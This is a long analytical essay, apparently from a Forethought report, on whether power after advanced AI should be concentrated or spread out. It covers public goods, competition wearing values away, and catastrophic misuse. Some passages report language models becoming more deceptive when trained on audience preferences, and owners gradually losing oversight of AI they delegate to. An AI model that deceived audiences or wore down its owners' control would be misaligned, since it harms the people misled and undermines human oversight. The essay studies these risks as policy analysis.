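In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman used poverty to illustrate the problem. Seeing poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally from its relief whether he or somebody else paid. People like him might be willing to give if everyone else did, but might give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but rarely in a large, impersonal one. Friedman generally distrusted big government, but he accepted this as a reason for the state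 to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

In *Moral public goods* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about herself as much as about all the peasants together. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But the noble cares about each peasant a millionth as much as about herself, so giving away a dollar is worth a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. A tax of a dollar on every noble raises $1,000 for the peasants, which is worth ten times as much to her as the dollar she pays. She would prefer even a 90 percent income tax, shared out equally, to no tax at all, though her favourite rate would be about 45 percent.

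A person has to care more about a cause to give to it alone than to support a tax for it, and this gap grows with the number of taxpayers. In Christiano's kingdom, a noble would have to care 100 times as much as the typical noble before she gave anything on her own. In a world of billions, the gap would be enormous. A reader of *Moral public goods* objected that some people are much more generous than others, so if the typical person supports a tax, perhaps the most generous quarter could pay for everything themselves. That might work in a village, where the gap is smaller.

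### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought works through an example with 10 billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. They can buy basics such as food and shelter, private projects that nobody else values, and a shared good that everyone values. A private project might be running simulated copies of oneself, and the shared good might be new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person's utility is

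√*x* + 0.025*y* + 5 × 10⁻¹²*g*,

where *x* is her spending on basics, *y* is her spending on private projects, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

Suppose first that one ruler owns everything. Once he has spent *x* dollars on basics, an extra dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√*x*) to him, which falls to 0.025 when *x* is $400. Beyond $400, a dollar is worth more to him in private projects. A dollar spent on the shared good would be worth only 5 × 10⁻¹² to him, so he spends nothing on it.

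If 10 billion people own $10,000 each and can't coordinate, each person reasons as the ruler did and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.

Suppose they agree that everyone will contribute the same amount. Each dollar a person contributes then adds $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to her (10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹²). That is twice the value of a dollar of private projects, so she spends nothing on those. She also cuts her spending on basics to $100, where 1/(2√*x*) equals 0.05.

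| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. But someone who secretly kept her money while everyone else paid would get 755, because she would enjoy both the shared good and her private projects. Each person is therefore tempted to free-ride, but if everyone does, they all get 260 again.

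### How large the group must be

Let *m* be the value to one person of a dollar spent on the shared good, relative to a dollar spent on her private projects. If *N* people each move a dollar from private projects to the shared good, each gives up 1 unit of value and gains *Nm*. They therefore benefit only if *N* is greater than 1/*m*. In the example, *m* is 5 × 10⁻¹² divided by 0.025, or 1 in 5 billion. With perfect coordination, a group of six billion would spend nearly everything on the shared good, but a group of four billion would spend nothing on it.

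Nobody knows what *m* would be in a future like this. Forethought thinks people could quite plausibly value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and finds a ratio of a few billion somewhat plausible. In the earlier model of promoters and rivals, cutting the number of powerholders from eight billion to eight million lost almost nothing. Here, the same cut would end all funding for the shared good if *m* were 1 in a billion, but would not reduce funding if *m* were 1 in a thousand. Twenty rulers would pay for a shared good only if each valued it at least 5 percent as much as private projects.

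Once a group is well above the threshold, its members' generosity matters far less than what they agree to fund. In a coordinated group of a million, people would give up their private projects whether their *m* was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

### When one ruler would pay more

These results assume that people always want to spend more on private projects. Suppose instead that each person's private wants are met once she has spent *T* on them. Her utility is then min(*x*, *T*) + *mg*, where *x* is now all her private spending and min means the smaller of the two. A ruler with a budget *B* spends *T* on himself and *B* − *T* on the shared good, because he gains nothing from further private spending. If *N* people divide the same budget and *Nm* is below 1, each satisfies her own wants first, even if they can coordinate, which leaves at most *B* − *NT* for the shared good.

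If the total budget is $100 trillion and each person's private wants are satisfied at $400, a single ruler spends all but $400 on the shared good, while 10 billion people with equal shares spend $96 trillion on it. If private wants are instead satisfied at $20,000, the ruler still spends almost everything on the shared good, but the people spend nothing on it because they have only $10,000 each. The difference would be small if everyone were so rich that satisfying all their private wants took only a tiny part of the budget. It would reverse if *Nm* were above 1, because a coordinated group would then spend its whole budget on the shared good.

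Private wants might also fade gradually. Take a utility of √*x* + *mg*, with *m* equal to 0.01 and $1 million to spend.

| | Private spending | Shared good |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $2,500 | $997,500 |
| 100 people, uncoordinated | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 100 people, coordinated | $25 | $999,975 |

Each uncoordinated person stops spending on herself at the same point as the ruler, but there are a hundred of them, so less is left for the shared good. Forethought finds the same ranking for a wider class of functions with diminishing returns. So if people can't coordinate, spreading power more widely can reduce spending on shared goods. This is a reason to worry about fragmented enforcement even when distributed control would otherwise be desirable. But the ruler in these examples has to care about the shared good, and someone who won power through ruthlessness might not.

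If everyone spends a fixed share of their resources on shared goods, regardless of what it achieves, the number of powerholders doesn't affect the total. At 6 percent, one ruler would give as much as 10 billion people with the same combined resources, whether or not those people coordinated. Many people seem to behave roughly like this today. They rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought.

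Forethought suggests that people might spend a fixed share of their wealth altruistically because of a bargain between their selfish and altruistic parts. If the selfish part cares less about each extra dollar while the altruistic part doesn't, the altruistic share grows with wealth, which would favour giving all the wealth to one person. Today's behaviour is a poor guide to which pattern would hold, as it is for the ratio of promoters to rivals.

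A ruler with unlimited private wants might still fund shared goods through acausal cooperation, in which agents who can't influence one another coordinate because they reason alike. If the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains many agents who reason as he does, his decision to contribute is evidence that they will contribute too. On some theories of rational choice, that gives him a reason to contribute. If he keeps his money, they will probably keep theirs, so he can't expect to free-ride. This requires him to accept such a theory and believe that the other agents exist, decide as he does and value the same good.

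### Why a smaller coalition may win

Some shared goods may appeal to only part of a group. Forethought imagines a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a billion of whom belong to her nation and share her nationalism. She values a dollar spent on private projects at 1, a dollar spent on her nation at 0.01, and a dollar spent on the good that everyone shares at 0.0001. If she and her compatriots each give a dollar to the nation, she gains 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million. If all 10 billion people each give a dollar to the good that everyone shares, she gains only 1 million. Either deal is far better for her than spending the dollar privately, but she prefers the one with her compatriots.

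A world government might not change this. If the world consisted of ten such nations, their representatives could agree to divide the tax revenue equally among the national projects. Every nationalist would prefer that to funding the universal good. The representatives would fund the universal good only if its larger number of supporters made up for how much less each one values it.

Separate national governments can have the opposite problem, funding too little of a good that their citizens do want. *Moral public goods* gives the example of people in rich countries who care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might send abroad 10 percent of the money it redistributes, though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50 percent. The United Nations set a target in 1970 for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but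 nobody can enforce it and most have never met it.

### Norms and contracts

Communities can use praise and blame to get people to contribute. Forethought suspects that this works only in groups of up to hundreds or thousands of people, which agrees with Friedman's view of small communities. Norms that demand too much or reward the wrong thing are also hard to renegotiate. Twenty rulers might be able to shame one another into paying, but twenty is probably too few to make paying worthwhile.

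Voluntary contracts could in principle include everyone who values a good. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If all of these people must sign, one mistaken or stubborn person can block the contract. If only 90 percent must sign, each person may hope to be among the 10 percent who don't pay.

Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good as much as 1 cent of private spending. They can each sign a contract that takes effect only if at least 900 people sign. Each signatory then pays $1, and everyone gets a benefit worth $9. A person's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign. If 900 or more others sign, the contract succeeds anyway and the person's dollar is wasted. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds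 only about a third of the time.

Larger groups can do even worse. Suppose 100 million people could each get a benefit worth $900 for $1. By the same equation, the contract would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the benefit were worth $90,000, the contract would succeed about 99 percent of the time. A contract could also succeed if everyone knew which 90 percent had to sign, since each required signer would know that the deal depended on her. But then people would compete to be left off the list.

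The contract's organiser could promise signers a small payment if it fails, but that doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride, because people who are tempted hope the contract will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, another scheme, uses a central fund to match people's donations, but without taxes it isn't clear who would supply that fund.

*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) shows that even in a group of two, a person can gain by not helping to fund a public good. In its example, one person has 3 units of wealth and the other has 4. If both join, they contribute 2 and 3 units and get 5 units of the good. If the first stays out, the second still buys 3 units, while the first keeps all her wealth and her utility rises from about 4.2 to 5.2. The second would also gain by staying out if the first joined.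 Saijo and Yamato prove that no mechanism of the kind they study can always make everyone want to join. The cases in which everyone would join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually disappear.

The instant coalitions of AI agents that Krier imagines would face this problem too. His residents who demand payment for a factory's pollution have an easier task than people funding a moral public good, because the payment can be limited to residents who take part, whereas people who gave nothing to end poverty can still be glad that it has ended. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that even if enforcing agreements costs nothing, people must first decide whether to join the bargaining. In their model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient result,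 though some coercion restores it.

People can sometimes profit from staying out of a joint project even when others could exclude them from using what it produces. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which some people wait for others to build something and then negotiate access to it, so the result is inefficient even though bargaining has no transaction costs.

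Real people may cooperate more than these models predict. In an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's model, Hong and Lim (2016) found that voluntary participation fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially in larger groups. This is a reason to keep looking for better contracts. Forethought also says it has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who contributed earlier.

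Advanced technology could let people free-ride in a new way, by changing their own values. Suppose an AI could tell exactly who valued a shared good, and offered only those people a contract to fund it. Someone who expected this could edit her values so that she no longer cared about the good. The AI would then leave her out of the contract, and others would pay for what she used to want. If everyone did the same, nobody would be left to pay. The contract's organiser could commit in advance to requiring a contribution from everyone who had ever cared, but people might rush to change their values before the organiser committed. This is the most speculative of these objections, since people might refuse to edit their deepest values to save money.

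### Taxes and what they buy

Nobody can opt out of a tax. In the worked example, everyone would vote for a tax of 99 percent, because it would raise their utility from 260 to 505. Christiano thinks his argument supports rates of perhaps 30 to 70 percent, because money does less for poor people as they become richer. Taxes also take money from people who don't value the good at all, and Christiano accepts that the most selfish people may lose a little.

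Support for a tax can collapse if too many people escape it. If six billion of the 10 billion people moved their wealth beyond its reach, the remaining four billion would fall below the threshold and no longer want to pay, even though their values hadn't changed. So it would be a bad sign if the largest fortunes began moving to places that don't contribute. Forethought thinks there can be more than one tax authority, but that there should be fairly few.

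However, voters may choose something worthless or cruel. Forethought's examples include leaving vast regions of space empty as nature preserves and punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. People might have done a little good by spending the money on themselves instead. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

That conclusion depends partly on how bad the cruel projects would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that private spending produces 1 unit of value per dollar, good shared projects produce 100, and cruel ones produce −100. If voters choose good projects nine times out of ten and cruel ones once, the average is 80, far better than private spending. If cruel projects produce −1,000 instead, the average is −10, which is worse than private spending. This is why people who think suffering matters much more than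 happiness should be warier of a powerful tax authority. Shared goals may also expose a group to threats, because an extortionist can target something that all its members care about.

A kind majority could still miss most of the achievable value. Human voters might fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of mind could flourish far more with the same resources. If there are moral truths, many people may put some weight on doing what is objectively best, so that goal would have unusually broad appeal. But like the nationalist, they might care more about something closer to their own lives. Before supporting a common fund, it would help to ask voters what they would spend it on, and check whether their answers include anything for beings who can't vote.

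## Whether competition wears values away

Powerholders who pay for shared goods have less left to reinvest than those who don't. If that difference persists, the free-riders will eventually own most of the world, and their values will shape the future even if they never attack or persuade anyone. This is a serious argument against dividing power, and it applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

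Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines digital people who can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on humour, friendship and art, while others only work and make more copies, and soon outnumber the rest. People may have evolved to enjoy play and display partly because these showed their health and skill, but digital people could prove their skill more efficiently. If unconscious programs could do the same work with fewer resources, even consciousness might disappear. Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

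Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes a wider class of traps in which people who sacrifice something they value gain an advantage, so everyone else has to sacrifice it too. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. If every farmer runs a filter that costs $300 a month, they each earn $700. A farmer who then switches his off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they have a reason to copy him.

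*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish. In the lake example, that much kindness might not be enough. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each. If he values another farmer's dollar at 5 cents, their losses count for about $50 to him, which is less than his gain. He would have to value it at about 30 cents to keep the filter on.

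An enforceable rule could solve the farmers' problem, as with other shared goods. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate this problem clearly enough from a harder one, which is that some values might be at a disadvantage even when nobody is stuck in a trap. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents who can't be talked out of a wasteful race because they only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

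### How small differences in growth add up

Suppose two groups start with equal resources and their annual growth rates differ by Δ. After *t* years, the slower group has e^(−Δ*t*) times as much as the faster one. The table shows the slower group's share of their combined resources.

| Gap in annual growth | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 50% | 48% | 27% |
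| 0.1 percentage points | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1 percentage point | 27% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |

Starting out rare only delays the result. If a group starts with a millionth of what everyone else has and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster, it catches up in about 13,800 years.

A moral commitment is more likely to create a lasting gap, and so to be at risk, if its cost rises with the economy. Keeping Earth habitable for ten billion people might cost a roughly fixed amount, which would become trivial as an economy spread across the solar system. Refusing to use digital workers who suffer might instead cost a share of all income. If investments return 5 percent a year but a group that refuses earns only 4.9 percent, the difference is enough to produce the middle row of the table.

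The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same for thousands of years. In real economies, laggards often catch up by copying the leaders, and leaders run into limits. The argument that competition erodes values therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking neither would happen.

### Races for empty space

Space settlement could provide such a reason. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models settlers who land at a star, build up resources and launch ships to further stars. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so the first ship to reach one gets it. Settlers who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind, and after enough generations everyone at the front is descended from those who moved on fastest.

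Hanson shows that this pressure would use up all the slack at the front. If settlers there could keep pace and still increase in number, some of their descendants could accept slower growth to travel faster, and they would pull ahead and become the new front. So the front is stable only when, on average, just one of all the ships launched from a star founds a new colony and the rest are lost on the way or fail to settle.

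However, the settlers at the front in Hanson's model use only the resources that allow fast growth. They leave the rest, which could include most starlight and most of the mass in stars, and more patient people might follow and use it. Hanson calculates that a second wave travelling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space, though he says he didn't examine slower waves carefully. The paper therefore gives less support than its title suggests to the fear that settlers racing to expand would consume everything.

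The model also needs settlers with varied values, colonies that make their own decisions, and many generations. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. There may not be many generations. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would copy itself and send the copies to the galaxy's stars. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that such long-range settlement leaves less room for selection than Hanson's short hops, but competition among the settlers might lead them to choose a different strategy.

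A race for empty galaxies would also penalise people who wanted to think first. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach, because space is expanding. A civilisation without rivals would therefore lose about one part in 50 million by reflecting for a century. But if a rival left a century earlier and travelled at the same speed, it would reach every galaxy first, and under Hanson's rule the people who had waited would get nothing. An agreement on who owns which galaxies, made before anyone leaves, would remove this penalty. Ships launched during the talks would be an early sign of failure.

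### Values that change within a group

A group can also keep all its resources and lose its values. Parents don't pass on their convictions exactly, and members of organisations forget why the founders started them. Suppose each new generation of settlers has a one in a million chance of abandoning the founders' values for good. If settlers crossed ten billion light years in hops of 100 light years, there would be 100 million generations, and almost no lineage would keep the original values. If they went straight to each galaxy and then to its stars, there would be two generations, and almost every lineage would keep those values. Digital minds could also check their values against a stored copy, though this would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

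Unlike random change, competition can push values in a particular direction. A charity might start a company to raise money, promote the managers who raise the most, and end up with directors who care mainly about the company's size. Carlsmith suggests that people who come to value useful things such as money or expansion for their own sake may gain a slight advantage. That advantage would gradually shift a group towards the locusts' values, even if nobody intended it.

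El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a similar process with language models that competed for simulated audiences. Training the models on what audiences preferred raised sales by 6.3 percent, but deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. In simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The models were instructed to be truthful, so this was partly a failure of alignment. But solving alignment wouldn't remove the temptation to deceive, because a seller who cared more about sales than honesty could ask for a less honest model.

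### Handing decisions to AI

Competition also puts pressure on owners to delegate, and they might lose control this way even if their stated values and wealth stayed the same. A company whose directors examine every decision may grow more slowly than one that leaves decisions to AI. The directors can keep their legal right to intervene but use it less and less, until they no longer understand the business well enough to use it sensibly. This is part of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without any single breakthrough in AI. They call for more research and data, as well as regulation and international coordination.

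Carlsmith agrees that human workers won't be able to compete with AI in the long run, but he distinguishes workers from the values that direct them. Parents who hire a security guard don't have to be good at fighting, and their love for their children determines what he protects. In the same way, AI could earn money and defend territory for people who couldn't do either themselves. Carlsmith thinks the worry behind gradual disempowerment is best understood as being about competition that would remain after alignment was solved.

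This answers the fear that people need jobs to have influence, but only if owners can still judge what their AI is doing for them. An owner who approves every proposal because she can't follow the reasons has little control over her AI. It would remain intent-aligned, but if she has stopped forming intentions about most of its choices, it has fewer intentions to follow. Those choices might still go well if the AI accurately predicted what she would want after careful thought, but she would then be relying on its prediction instead of her own judgement.

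*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025) for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could cause bank failures or bring to power a government that closes data centres. An interruption would give people time to notice what they were losing, but it could also be violent or give a small group an excuse to take control. The possibility of an interruption therefore makes the gradual scenario less certain without making the future safer.

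A simple way to measure how much control people keep is to track how often they reverse an AI's recommendations and whether the reversals have any effect. A falling rate could just mean that the advice has improved. It would be more worrying if the people who approved the decisions could no longer explain them, or if a company lost its investors within months of reversing a recommendation.

### Copying the winner's strategy

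The best-known reply to the argument from competition uses an idea from mathematics. In some board games, such as Hex, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this to AI. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. This influence is flexible, so they can later use it for whatever they value.

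A promoter who competes with someone who wants only paperclips can invest in the same things he does and defend them just as fiercely. Their behaviour differs only at the end, when he makes paperclips and she builds flourishing societies. If people with good values hold 99 percent of all resources and he holds the rest, they can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources and methods as his. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as he does, so good values would keep about 99 percent, and the growth gap in the table would be zero.

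A person can't copy a rival's winning strategy and stay true to her values if the strategy itself destroys something she values. This would be the case if the most productive economy ran on suffering workers, or if winning required lies she refuses to tell. Carlsmith adds other possible disadvantages of having good values. Good people may have to protect frail human bodies, and they may use resources to stop their successors' values from changing, while a rival who doesn't mind such changes can use those resources elsewhere. Bad values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks that is too short a record to show that no harsher system could outcompete them.

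He accepts that some of these examples pick the opponent unfairly. A rival may have scruples and weaknesses too, and locusts can win only if somebody creates agents that want growth for its own sake, which may never happen on a large scale. The assumption only has to hold against values that people or their AI systems come to have, not against every imaginable set of values.

Human mistakes could also make it fail. In a debate with Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's true goals with superhuman planning. Christiano replied that users wouldn't have to choose the strategy themselves. They could ask their AI to gain influence and keep it under their control, then decide later how to use it. But he worried that people who misunderstand the long-term future or don't care about it might give their resources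 to a badly chosen AI.

That exchange concerned humans competing with unaligned AI. When every powerholder has intent-aligned AI, the same mistakes favor the most competent powerholders, whatever their values. For example, a promoter who insists on choosing every investment herself, instead of giving her AI a broad instruction early, may lose her share to a rival who delegates.

### Patience and risk

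Some good values might have an advantage. Suppose investments return 5 percent a year. Easygoers spend a fifth of their income, so their wealth grows at 4 percent, while promoters reinvest everything and grow at 5 percent. Promoters who start with 1 percent of the wealth would own 99.6 percent after 1,000 years. They can wait because they care about the distant future and don't need much for themselves.

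But competition here rewards patience whether or not the patient actor's values are good. A rival who wants to fill galaxies with shrines to himself can wait just as long as a promoter, and a locust never wants to stop. Patience would therefore help promoters overtake easygoers, but not these other two. It could even hurt an arrangement that depended on easygoers staying rich enough to vote for moderation.

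People with linear values may also take too many risks. Suppose a bet offers a 60 percent chance of doubling a fortune and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Someone with linear values should accept every time, because each bet raises her expected wealth by 20 percent. After ten such bets, her expected wealth is about six times what she started with, but she has only a 0.6 percent chance of having anything left. Lawrence Blume and David Easley show in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) that among investors who save at the same rate, markets favour those who care about the logarithm of their wealth. Such investors would never make this bet. Promoters could reduce the danger by spreading their resources over many independent bets.

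### Where growth stops

Exponential growth can't continue for long on a cosmic timescale. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sun emits about 20 trillion times as much. If our energy use grew 2 percent a year, we would need all of the sun's output in about 1,500 years. If two groups started with equal shares and one grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly, its share would fall to 18 percent by then. That is a heavy loss, but its share would fall to 0.005 percent if growth could continue for 10,000 years.

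Faster growth doesn't make this worse if the relative gap between growth rates stays the same. A group whose growth rate was always 5 percent lower than its rival's would end up with 18 percent of the economy, whether filling the solar system took 1,500 years or 150. If its growth rate were only 1 percent lower, it would keep 42 percent.

Beyond the solar system, growth depends on how fast ships can travel. The number of stars within reach rises with the cube of the distance travelled, much more slowly than exponential growth. If two groups settled different regions and one travelled 1 percent faster, the slower group would still fill about 97 percent as much space. It would lose far more if they competed for the same stars, because the faster group would always arrive first.

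Once every star had an owner, patient groups could start spending their resources without falling behind, if they could defend what they owned. A reader of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favours defenders at perhaps 80 percent, and estimates that unrestrained locusts would therefore destroy only about 20 percent of the future's value on average. Stars are far apart, so attackers need much more time and material than defenders who are already there. But the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about a kind of war that nobody has fought. A defender's advantage also wouldn't protect a claim to a galaxy that its owner hasn't reached yet.

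The losses matter less if a locust world has some value. Locusts would have to be intelligent, since they need to build spaceships and solve new problems. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself would be conscious, and he compares a possible locust world to nature, which mixes beauty and suffering. But he doesn't rely on such a world having value, and he thinks a terrible one is plausible enough to justify restricting some kinds of competition.

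### Whether one ruler would escape competition

A single ruler over all humanity could forbid races and the creation of locusts, but a dictator of one country couldn't, because he would still have to keep up with other countries. Alexander likewise thinks authoritarian societies would probably lose to foreign rivals that accepted no limits. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to protect human values from competition everywhere. Even that might not be enough if humanity met expansionist aliens, but Carlsmith suspects there are none within reach.

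Competition would continue inside the regime. Suppose the ruler favors ministries that please him, so that their budgets grow 1 percentage point faster each year than those of honest ministries. The table applies to ministries as well as to nations, so honest ministries that started with half the total budget would have 27 percent after a century. The ruler could reset the budgets at any time if he noticed the problem, but the ministries advising him would be the ones that had grown.

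Struggles over succession also favour particular traits. Mehmed II's law code allowed a new Ottoman sultan to kill his brothers to prevent civil war, and in 1595 Mehmed III had nineteen of his strangled. The dynasty later confined princes to the palace instead. Ibrahim spent most of his early life there in fear of execution, became sultan in 1640 with no experience of government, and was deposed and killed in 1648. Although the empire had only one ruler throughout, the first custom rewarded ruthlessness and the second produced unprepared sultans.

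A ruler who never died would avoid this problem in its usual form. But he would still replace his AI systems and might alter his own mind, and each change would be a kind of succession. He would also find it hard to govern distant settlers, because a message to the Andromeda galaxy and its reply would take about 5 million years. Unless he could build his rules into the settlers' AI before they left, they would effectively be independent powerholders.

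The argument for preventing the erosion of values therefore mainly supports unified enforcement, which an elected government could provide as well as a ruler could. But an authority strong enough to stop harmful competition could also suppress people who were merely different. Carlsmith expects good futures to need some limits on competition, but warns that these limits could bring tyranny or end learning and experiment.

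An authority has less to supervise when it forbids fewer activities. If it banned only the creation of agents that value nothing but growth, almost every way of life that people now want could continue. To stop any group from growing faster than average, it would have to control all of those ways of life constantly. Under either ban, inspectors could compare the growth of groups that obey burdensome rules with that of groups that secretly break them. If the rule-breakers kept growing faster, the authority would have to improve its enforcement or make obeying less burdensome before the rule-breakers became too rich to restrain.

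## When wide access lets one actor cause a catastrophe

The main security argument for concentrated control is that advanced AI may give everyone who controls it the power to kill billions of people, and that if billions of people had this power, somebody would use it. Authorities can usually tolerate a few violations of a ban, but not if a single violation could be this deadly.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

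In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions can't be undone. Nuclear weapons turned out grey, partly because they need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks that if anyone could have made them from common materials, many cities would have been destroyed, because in any large population a few people would use such a weapon out of hatred or curiosity, or for extortion.

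According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

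Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could and that no punishment would deter them. At exactly one in a million, eight billion people would include 8,000 of them, while a group of 10,000 would have only a 1 percent chance of including any. Changing people's motives would help much less than restricting access. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a new technology might let each of those who remained kill a million people, or everyone.

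Well-meaning people can also cause a catastrophe by mistake. Suppose 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a disastrous experiment to be safe. If each can go ahead alone, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A single authority with the same judgement would have only a 5 percent chance of going ahead. But central control doesn't prevent errors. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million.

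### Why AI might favour the most ruthless

Herd's second reason for wanting very few people to control superintelligence is that it could invent new weapons and build still stronger AI. Balances of power lasted in the past, he argues, because rulers depended on their subjects and nobody could create new kinds of power quickly. Superintelligence would keep changing each side's strength, so rivals could never be sure they were safe. The first to use a new weapon might win everything, which would favour people willing to strike first.

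In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) share part of this worry. They argue that if several people have aligned AI that is much more capable than humans, any one of them could try to subjugate everyone else. But they also think that plausibly nobody can be trusted with a monopoly on such AI, so they don't support Herd's solution.

Defenders would have to cope with every kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose there are 20 kinds of attack and defenders have a 95 percent chance of coping with each. If these chances are independent, defenders have only a 36 percent chance of coping with all 20. That chance would be higher if the same strengths, such as good government, helped against many kinds of attack.

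Herd thinks wide access to today's AI, and perhaps to the next generation, probably makes the world safer. He objects only to spreading AI that could take over the world, create weapons that threaten humanity, or quickly build other AI that could do either. For AI that capable, he sees concentrated control as the less dangerous of two bad options.

### Surveillance as a source of power

If many people had such AI, somebody would have to make sure that none of them was secretly building weapons or stronger AI. Herd expects this surveillance to become more intrusive over time, because computers and factories will need less space and inspectors will have more places to watch. Whoever ran it would have supreme power, which would defeat the purpose of spreading AI widely.

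Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't recommend building it, but points out that a threat might appear with only days of warning, which would be too late to start building it.

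Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were plotting mass murder, and the system caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly flag no more than one in every 10,000 innocent people.

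A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. As a safeguard, he suggests a rule that several independent parties must approve before the system operates, and that officials see only the information they need. Herd thinks encryption might allow many parties to run the monitoring together. Neither shows that such a system would work, and it would still matter who controlled the body that acted on the alerts.

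The hypothesis does not imply that a few people should control everything. The policing it requires only has to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, and the world body only has to prevent disasters such as wars with weapons of mass destruction. An elected authority could do both. But Bostrom acknowledges that a dominant superpower would also meet these requirements if it could impose the necessary measures in an emergency.

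### Defences that improve too

cousin_it doubts that small groups will ever be able to threaten the whole world, because technology strengthens defenders as well as attackers. Other people's AI could find a cure for an engineered disease, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and a state's AI could stop a cyberattack. Larger weapons would be easier to detect. He thinks small groups would mostly use AI to support themselves and to resist people in power on a small scale.

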